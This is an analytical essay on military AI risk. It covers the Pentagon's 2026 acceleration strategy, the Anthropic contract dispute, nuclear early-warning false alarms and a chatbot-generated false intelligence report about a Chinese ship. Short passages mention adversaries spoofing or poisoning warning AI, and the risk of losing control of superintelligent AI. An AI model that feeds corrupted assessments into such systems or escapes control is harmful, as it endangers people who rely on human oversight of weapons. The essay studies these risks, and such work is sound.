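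There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe move also raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

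The experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis found that players reacted to each other. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Setbacks in the experiment affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a military accident could harm both sides. The results give some support to the idea that risk-taking is contagious, but less support to the claim in the paper's title.

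### The Pentagon's acceleration strategy

The race in the model has one finish line and one winner, whereas armed forces field many AI systems and keep replacing them. Safety and military effectiveness are also not entirely opposed, because a weapon that fails in battle gives its owner no advantage. The trade-off between speed and precaution can still apply to military AI, and the American government has been unusually open about it.

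The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

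Hegseth backed the sentence with specific orders. The department must deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and make this a primary criterion when buying them. The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, alongside contracting and hiring rules. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Seven projects must report how quickly they deploy. One of them, Agent Network, is developing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks.

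These orders show that the department's leaders were willing to trade precaution for speed. It is unclear how much precaution the department has given up, because it does not publish the error rates of the systems it fields. The board also has no power over some limits. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) discusses the memorandum alongside binding requirements that Congress imposed in its defence authorisation act for 2026.

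The strategy fits the race model poorly in one respect, because Hegseth wrote that the United States was ahead and had to build on its lead. In the model with public information, a leader with a wide margin has room to be careful, and in the experiment being ahead tended to make players more cautious. American officials may not trust the lead to last, may doubt that better models will translate into better armed forces, or may think the alignment risks are small. The memorandum is compatible with any of these explanations. In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer closely followed the reasoning of the security dilemma in rejecting calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

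### How many people use it

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that it passed one million unique users within two months. In May, a senior official put the department's AI users at 1.5 million, up from about 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). By July, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users, who had built more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Graham reports that more than two million people, about two-thirds of the department's three million staff, used it in a single week in September.

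Most of this use is probably far from any battlefield. Early users quoted in BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never* praised the platform for writing memos, slides and award citations, while others doubted its military value and worried about invented facts. A count of users measures staff familiarity with the tools, but gives little indication of how many commanders rely on them for decisions that could start or widen a war.

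### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The strategy also required officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The department was already at odds over the same demand with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its contract terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

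The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. In late 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could cause. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect the government from sabotage and spying, or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

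Courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that the company could not see how the military used Claude or enforce its limits by technical means. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. The majority held that the law's application depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought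 the statute required malicious intent.

The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

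The bargaining matters more here than the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, so competition among suppliers meant he could avoid a limit that Anthropic considered essential for safety. Adding teams has the same effect in the race model, although here the teams are companies competing for a contract. But rivalry did not remove every limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If those clauses are as firm as OpenAI says, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it punished Anthropic for demanding. It is unclear how the clauses fit with "any lawful use".

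### What China's military has tried to buy

China's military has published requests for proposals that show what AI it wants, though China has published nothing as blunt as Hegseth's memorandum. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army issued in 2023 and 2024, and concentrates on those concerning command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

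Some of the requests are for decision-support systems that would scan news and social media to predict unrest and political tension. Others are for systems that would detect American ships and submarines, or control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Chinese commanders have a particular reason to want decision support, because the military's leaders doubt their own officers' judgment. Buying such tools for that reason could be dangerous, because officers with poor judgment may also be bad at spotting a machine's mistakes.

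Many of the requests set deadlines of three to six months and offer small budgets. Probasco and her colleagues read this as a sign of quick experiments, many of which the military may expect to fail. The collection is good evidence of what China's military wants. But it leaves out classified purchases, contains no major weapons, and doesn't show which systems worked or entered service, so it is weak evidence of what the military has.

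The study also illustrates the security dilemma. It found that China was prototyping quickly and concluded that the United States therefore had more reason to speed up its own purchasing and to invest in ways of deceiving Chinese sensors. It also recommended talks with Beijing on the responsible use of decision-support systems. A Chinese analyst reading Hegseth's memorandum could reasonably draw the same conclusions for China.

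### Whether arms races lead to war

Racing could raise the risk of catastrophe by making war more likely, as well as by making the weapons less reliable. The oldest formal account is by Lewis Fry Richardson, whose model of the timing and size of wars Clauset tested. In Richardson's model of an arms race, a state's stock of arms x changes over time according to

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

where y is the rival's stock, k is how strongly the state reacts to it, a is the drag of cost and g is grievance. The rival has an equation of the same form, with its own reaction l and drag b. If k × l is greater than a × b, the two sides' reactions outweigh their costs and the build-up can grow without limit. But the equations describe spending, and whether a build-up ends in war is a question for the historical record.

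Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of states and counted each pair separately. When Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different measures, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) again found that build-ups made escalation more likely, but Sample's later work found little sign of the effect among major powers after 1945. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) identified arms races among rivals without first looking for disputes, and also found that arms races raised the likelihood of war.

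All of these studies face the problem that expected wars also cause arms races. In Richardson's model, a state with a grievance (the term g) arms even if its rival has no weapons, and the same grievance could lead to war directly. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of states, arming has no effect on war. Fifty pairs are hostile, of which 80 percent arm and 40 percent fight. The other fifty are calm, of which 20 percent arm and 5 percent fight. Among the pairs that arm, 33 percent go to war, against 12 percent of those that don't. A researcher who saw only the arming and the wars would conclude that arms races nearly triple the risk of war.

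Researchers try to control for hostility, but they can't measure it well, and governments know things about their rivals that no data set contains. Arming can also prevent a war by convincing an opponent that it would lose. The evidence suggests that mutual build-ups are a warning sign of war and perhaps a modest cause of it. It is weakest for nuclear-armed powers. These findings may not apply to AI, because the studies measured military spending and armaments, and software makes up a small and mostly hidden part of both.

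### Is it an arms race at all?

Sceptics doubt that militaries are rushing. Armed forces are large and cautious, and officers whose lives depend on their equipment have good reason to reject tools that fail. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that new military technology spreads slowly when organisations must change how they work to use it well, as they surely must with AI. The Pentagon's record offers some support for this view. The January strategy was its third for accelerating AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The department announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the rollout only in September.

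Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) objects to the term "arms race," which usually means rapid, competitive growth in weapons or military spending. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, and militaries spend too little on it to fit that definition. The label may even do harm, because officials who believe they are in a race have a reason to act as if they were. The payoff example shows that this belief alone can lead both sides to field AI early.

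Scharre nevertheless warns of a race to the bottom on safety, which could happen without a surge in spending if each side cuts its testing for fear of being second. Slow adoption does restrain this race, but Hegseth's strategy aims to remove many of the procedures that cause the delay, and the armed forces have already gone beyond office work by using AI for targeting in the war with Iran. Caution may also weaken as the perceived prize grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials racing towards AI far beyond human ability might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it. For the systems that militaries field today, the objection weakens the comparison with past naval and nuclear build-ups more than the argument about testing.

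## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Deploying an untested system would be especially dangerous in nuclear early warning, where an error could reach a president within minutes. Computers have processed warning data since the Cold War, and several times they have shown attacks that were not happening. How officers handled those false alarms is some of the best evidence of how officers today might handle a mistaken warning from AI.

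### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

Four American command centres shared warning data at the time. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado received signals from every warning satellite and radar. It sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Those three also received data directly from the sensors that could detect submarine-launched missiles.

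On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm any missiles. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had passed into the live display, and nobody could establish how. Newspapers blamed a worker for loading the wrong tape, but Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that testers could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

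The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that some 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places the story in November 1979, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) connects it with the alarm of 3 June 1980.

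Podvig pieced together that second alarm from official accounts that disagree on some details:

| Time | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
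| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference, the lowest level of warning call |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
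| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some zeros into twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explained to Carter that NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its officers could not see the false numbers they were sending out. But stray twos cannot account for the 9,000 missiles that appeared briefly on a display on 28 May, and the suspect circuit did not fail again in tests.

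Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarm for the Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that officers recognised it as false within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern and the numbers differed between centres. The officers continued the alert procedures anyway. The senators accepted that the duty officer called the higher conference to close the matter. Podvig finds this too generous, since NORAD had already judged the data false nine minutes earlier. He thinks the officers were following checklists that had no step for dealing with a display nobody trusted.

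Three days later, NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the error when it recurred. New software meant to catch the fault missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because only people could order a response and an attack would have required many more steps after aircraft started their engines. In 1985 GAO, the congressional audit agency, said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since a premature take-off would not have meant that a launch order was close.

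### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite control centre south of Moscow received a warning that the United States had launched a missile. Warnings of four more launches followed. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a likely explanation. The satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun had lined up, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep natural light out of them.

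Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. According to Chatham House, other satellites seemed to confirm the first one's warning, and the computer gave it the highest reliability rating. The rating made Petrov suspicious because he did not think such high reliability was possible under those conditions. Poor weather ruled out a visual check, and no radar confirmed the launches. Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50.

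Chatham House judges that the incident could very easily have led to nuclear war. The popular account that Petrov personally prevented a war assumes that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning. Podvig and others think it planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory, and at least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre. If they are right, the worst immediate result of a wrong report would have been a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate. Even that would have been dangerous in 1983, because American intelligence might have noticed it.

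### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Its path looked to Russian radar operators like that of a missile launched from an American submarine. Such a missile could have exploded at high altitude to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the operators. Within minutes they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

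President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) sets out the competing accounts. One former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Russia was losing prestige in its war in Chechnya, and its early-warning officers were resisting a merger with another service, so both the government and the officers had reasons to dramatise the event. The sceptics have the better case, although much of it rests on private conversations with Russian officers.

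### What an alarm means in calm and in crisis

The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on a day without one. On a calm day, when the prior probability of attack is one in a million, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.001), or about 0.1 percent. In a crisis that raises the prior to 1 in 100, that probability is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.00099), or about 91 percent.

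The table adds a second sensor of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first:

| Probability of attack | Calm day | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 0.0001% | 1% |
| First sensor alarms, no word from the second | 0.1% | 91% |
| First sensor alarms, second shows nothing | 0.001% | 9% |
| Both sensors alarm | 49% | 99.99% |

An alarm is therefore more likely to indicate a real attack when tension is high, even if the equipment works exactly as before. The third row shows why officers look for a second source. If radar detects nothing, the probability of attack in a crisis falls from 91 to 9 percent. A second sensor is this useful only if its false alarms are independent of the first's. If a tenth of one sensor's false alarms also appeared on the other, through shared software for example, the probability of attack after a double alarm on a calm day would be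 only about 1 percent instead of 49.

A 1 in 100 chance of attack per day is an extreme assumption, amounting to 12 percent over the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. The assumed false-alarm rate, however, may be too low. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, including one in October 1979, when radar reported a missile off Oregon that was actually a falling rocket body. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that a White House aide on the call wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. If false alarms reached that level roughly once every five months, an alarm during the crisis would have had about a 60 percent chance of being real.

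Leaders make a rough version of this judgment, though they are unlikely to calculate it and nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack. A leader who already expects an attack needs less evidence to believe that one has begun. Civilizational stress could therefore raise nuclear risk without first causing a war, by making great powers more suspicious of each other.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

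Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some systems will eventually fail badly however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so faults in separate parts can combine in ways no designer foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. By "normal" Perrow meant that the accidents come from the system's structure, not that they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. NORAD's line-checking message is a good example, since engineers added it to make the system more dependable and it carried the false attack warning.

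Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) applied normal accident theory to American nuclear forces. Sagan describes how, on the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite happened to come over the horizon. Sagan also argued that military organisations learn poorly from false alarms because they have reasons to hide them or to blame a cheap computer chip. He added that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have had worse consequences if they had come during a crisis or a real Soviet missile test.

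Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. On this view, the response to the June 1980 false alarm was a success because people caught the machine's error. La Porte also objected that the group had described how such organisations work and had never promised that they would stay safe.

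The record partly supports both theories. NORAD learned from its false alarms, building a separate test facility after 1979 and changing the message format after 1980, but in 1985 GAO found that false events had not stopped. The comparison with aircraft carriers is also imperfect. Carrier crews land aircraft every day and soon discover their mistakes, while warning crews often dismiss false alarms but get no practice at recognising a real attack. Neither theory gives a probability of accidental war, and both can explain why none has happened yet.

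### Where AI enters warning systems

In 1980, officers could dismiss the faulty display because they could see the sensor readings on the same boards. AI could remove that safeguard if it merged the readings into a single assessment.

The United States has disclosed the most about AI in its warning systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, says AI is already part of early warning and signal processing. Most of the AI it describes is an older kind that follows written rules, for instance to combine warning data from several centres. The specialists thought the military was probably exploring machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples, but could not tell whether it was considering generative models. Much of the American system is too old to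 run modern AI. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. This shows that the Space Force wanted such software, but not that it is in service.

Outsiders have to infer how China guards against false alarms. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China probably does not require two independent kinds of sensor to agree before it retaliates. They point to Chinese military research on using AI to fuse data from many sensors, and to a review of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI whose authors worried mainly about missing real threats. They also found few public proposals for political safeguards against false alarms. This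 evidence is suggestive but thin, because research papers show what engineers are studying, not what commanders use, and a secretive state could have a two-sensor rule without discussing it. Richter and Tom say that high confidence is impossible.

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a Chinese scholar who argues that AI would make early warning more reliable and misjudgment less likely. Others worry that officers will not understand or trust an opaque system's conclusions in an emergency.

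India's official papers on military AI deal mainly with border security and conventional fighting, and a 2022 defence ministry report on its uses does not contain the word "nuclear". Russia's current practice is largely unknown, but automated judgment is nothing new there. The designers of the satellites that misled Petrov's centre were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals. (Perimeter, the Soviet system for semi-automatic retaliation, dealt with launch orders and not with warning.)

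### Too few attacks to learn from

There has never been a large nuclear attack, so a program that learns from examples has no real ones to learn from. Developers can use missile tests, space launches, conventional strikes and simulations, but a real attack might resemble none of these, especially if the attacker designed it not to. Simulations can also cause false alarms, as in 1979, when NORAD's warning displays showed a simulated Soviet missile attack as if it were real.

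Testing has the same problem. To be 95 percent confident that a system detects at least 99 percent of attacks, testers would need to see it catch about 300 in a row, since 0.99^299 is roughly 0.05. To show with the same confidence that it gives a false alarm on no more than one day in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a false alarm, and they might have to start over after a major software update.

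Operating experience helps early-warning crews recognize false alarms more than it helps them recognize attacks. In September 1983, the Soviet satellites had been in service for only about a year, too short a time to reveal all the ways sunlight and clouds could resemble a missile launch. Forden and colleagues note that Russia later stationed a satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, and went on to collect more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena.

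An opponent could also try to deceive, or "spoof", the system by imitating a signal in front of a sensor, altering data on its way to a command centre or corrupting the examples a program learns from. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that such tampering could spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.

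Few states would want a nuclear-armed opponent to believe it was under attack, so a faked attack seems more likely to come from a third party. A state planning a real attack would gain more from a series of minor false alarms that taught officers to ignore their screens. Hart and Goldwater raised this possibility in 1980 when they asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

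### Whether AI could make warning safer

AI could also prevent false alarms. Agahi suggests that it could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, spot a sensor that is behaving oddly and sort through data faster than people can. On 3 June 1980, a program that continuously compared SAC's display with the sensor readings could have exposed the mismatch within seconds, but it would not have required AI. NORAD fixed the problem with ordinary software and a different message format, and the Soviet Union dealt with reflected sunlight by adding a satellite. The specialists at the 2025 workshop wanted the government to compare AI with simpler remedies before adopting it.

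If AI cut the illustrative false-alarm rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 per day, the chance of a false alarm during a ten-day crisis would fall from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The probability that an alarm meant a real attack would rise from 91 to 99 percent, so a leader might act more quickly on the rare false one. The overall danger would still fall unless the leader became at least ten times as likely to act on a false alarm. The improvement would be much less valuable if officers showed automation bias, trusting the system more than its error rate justified.

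Hays argues that clearer warning data might leave leaders more time to decide, but leaders might not use that time to think. Some participants in the 2025 workshop feared that fast answers would encourage fast decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a later meeting at which one panellist argued that delay is useful because it leaves room for diplomacy.

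Podvig argues that if officers saw only an AI system's overall assessment on their screens, a call to NORAD might settle nothing, because NORAD might not know how the system had reached that assessment. Richter and Tom describe a safer design in which separate programs assess the data from each kind of sensor. Officers could then check whether satellite and radar agree, and a combined assessment could serve as advice.

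### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of how a state's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that cover AI. It argues that older reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately, and that AI may undermine both assumptions. The new reviews would also have to cover intelligence and cyber tools outside nuclear command that shape what leaders believe in a crisis.

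The Federation of American Scientists' proposed framework suggests that reviewers could test AI together with its operators, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. They could also have specialists attack the system in known ways to see how the AI and its operators respond. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance for judging such uses of AI.

A review every few years could miss changes to software that is updated every few months, so each significant update would need its own tests. Secrecy is a harder problem, because an outside panel can judge independently only if the military shows it the real system and its errors. A government can begin these reviews without a treaty or a rival's consent, since having fewer false alarms makes a state safer whatever its opponents do.

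## AI errors in intelligence and the limits of human checking

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had introduced the error at an analyst's desk, and it passed through ordinary staff work without involving warning satellites or nuclear command. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

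### The Chinese ship

The Indian Express gives one of the fuller accounts of CNN's reporting. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some classified intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, together with public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to write up the finding as an intelligence report, then sent it across the military. Armed troops were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

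Several people could have caught the mistake earlier:

| Step | What happened | A check that could have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the chatbot | It combined intercepts and public sources and misidentified the cargo | Trace the nuclear claim to a specific line in a specific source |
| Write-up | AI put the finding into the form of a standard report | Label the claim as a chatbot's inference and state how uncertain it is |
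| Release | The report went out across the military | Have a second analyst read the sources without seeing the chatbot's answer |
| Planning | Forces prepared to board and aircraft took off | Ask for separate evidence before take-off |
| Last review | Officials examined the report and found the error | This check worked |

It is not publicly known whether anyone tried the earlier checks. CNN relied on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. One called the report "entirely false", and the judgment that it "almost started a war" also comes from a single source. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. Two weeks later, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's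 risks* (Keating, 2026) still relied on CNN's account and stated that nobody outside knew how the error had come to light. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching it.

The sources agree on the basic story, which is plausible, but the details are less certain. In Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, one of the more dramatic retellings, officials find the error only minutes before the operation, with armed soldiers already airborne. Other accounts have the aircraft in the air but the troops still preparing.

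How China would have responded to a boarding is also unknown. Two older cases suggest that war was far from certain. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. China protested but did not use force. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens, after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. China suspended military talks but again did not use force. But China was much weaker then, and neither incident took place during a major American war in a region that supplies much of China's oil.

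### How a guess becomes a finding

The *Yinhe* and Belgrade cases show that intelligence services could make errors of this kind without AI. AI makes it easier to mistake a weak inference for a strong one.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst's second use of AI put the claim into the format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Writing a clear report used to take effort, and an analyst with thin evidence often found the gaps while writing. A language model can produce the same assured prose in seconds whether the evidence is good or bad, so a polished report no longer suggests that someone has thought it through.

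Doubts also tend to get lost as a claim passes from person to person. An analyst may know that a chatbot only suggested what the cargo might be, but the next reader sees a sentence in a report, and the commander may hear a one-line summary. American standards for finished intelligence require analysts to describe their sources and state their uncertainty, though it is unclear whether those standards covered this report. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

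If a second agency puts the same material into the same model as the first, its agreement adds almost no evidence, just as a second warning sensor adds little if it shares the first one's software. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of suspicious ships carry nuclear components, and that a model flags 90 percent of those ships and 5 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, a flagged ship has about a 15 percent chance of carrying nuclear components. If a second, fully independent analysis with the same error rates also flags the ship, the probability rises to about 77 percent. If the second agency has merely repeated the first one's query, the probability stays near 15 percent, and a commander who treats the two reports as independent will overestimate it fivefold.

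None of the accounts of the Chinese ship mentions a second agency confirming the report, so this danger is an inference about the system, not part of the incident. The conditions for it seem to exist. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, and intelligence experts said agencies have no common standard for verifying the tools' output. Buying from several suppliers would help only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

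Checks that rely on the same faulty data can agree on a wrong answer even when no AI is involved. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that none of the military and intelligence databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location. The databases were all out of date, so checking the target against several of them did not reveal the error.

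### Experiments on trusting machines

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may well be right, but confirming it would require knowing what the analyst checked and how much time they had.

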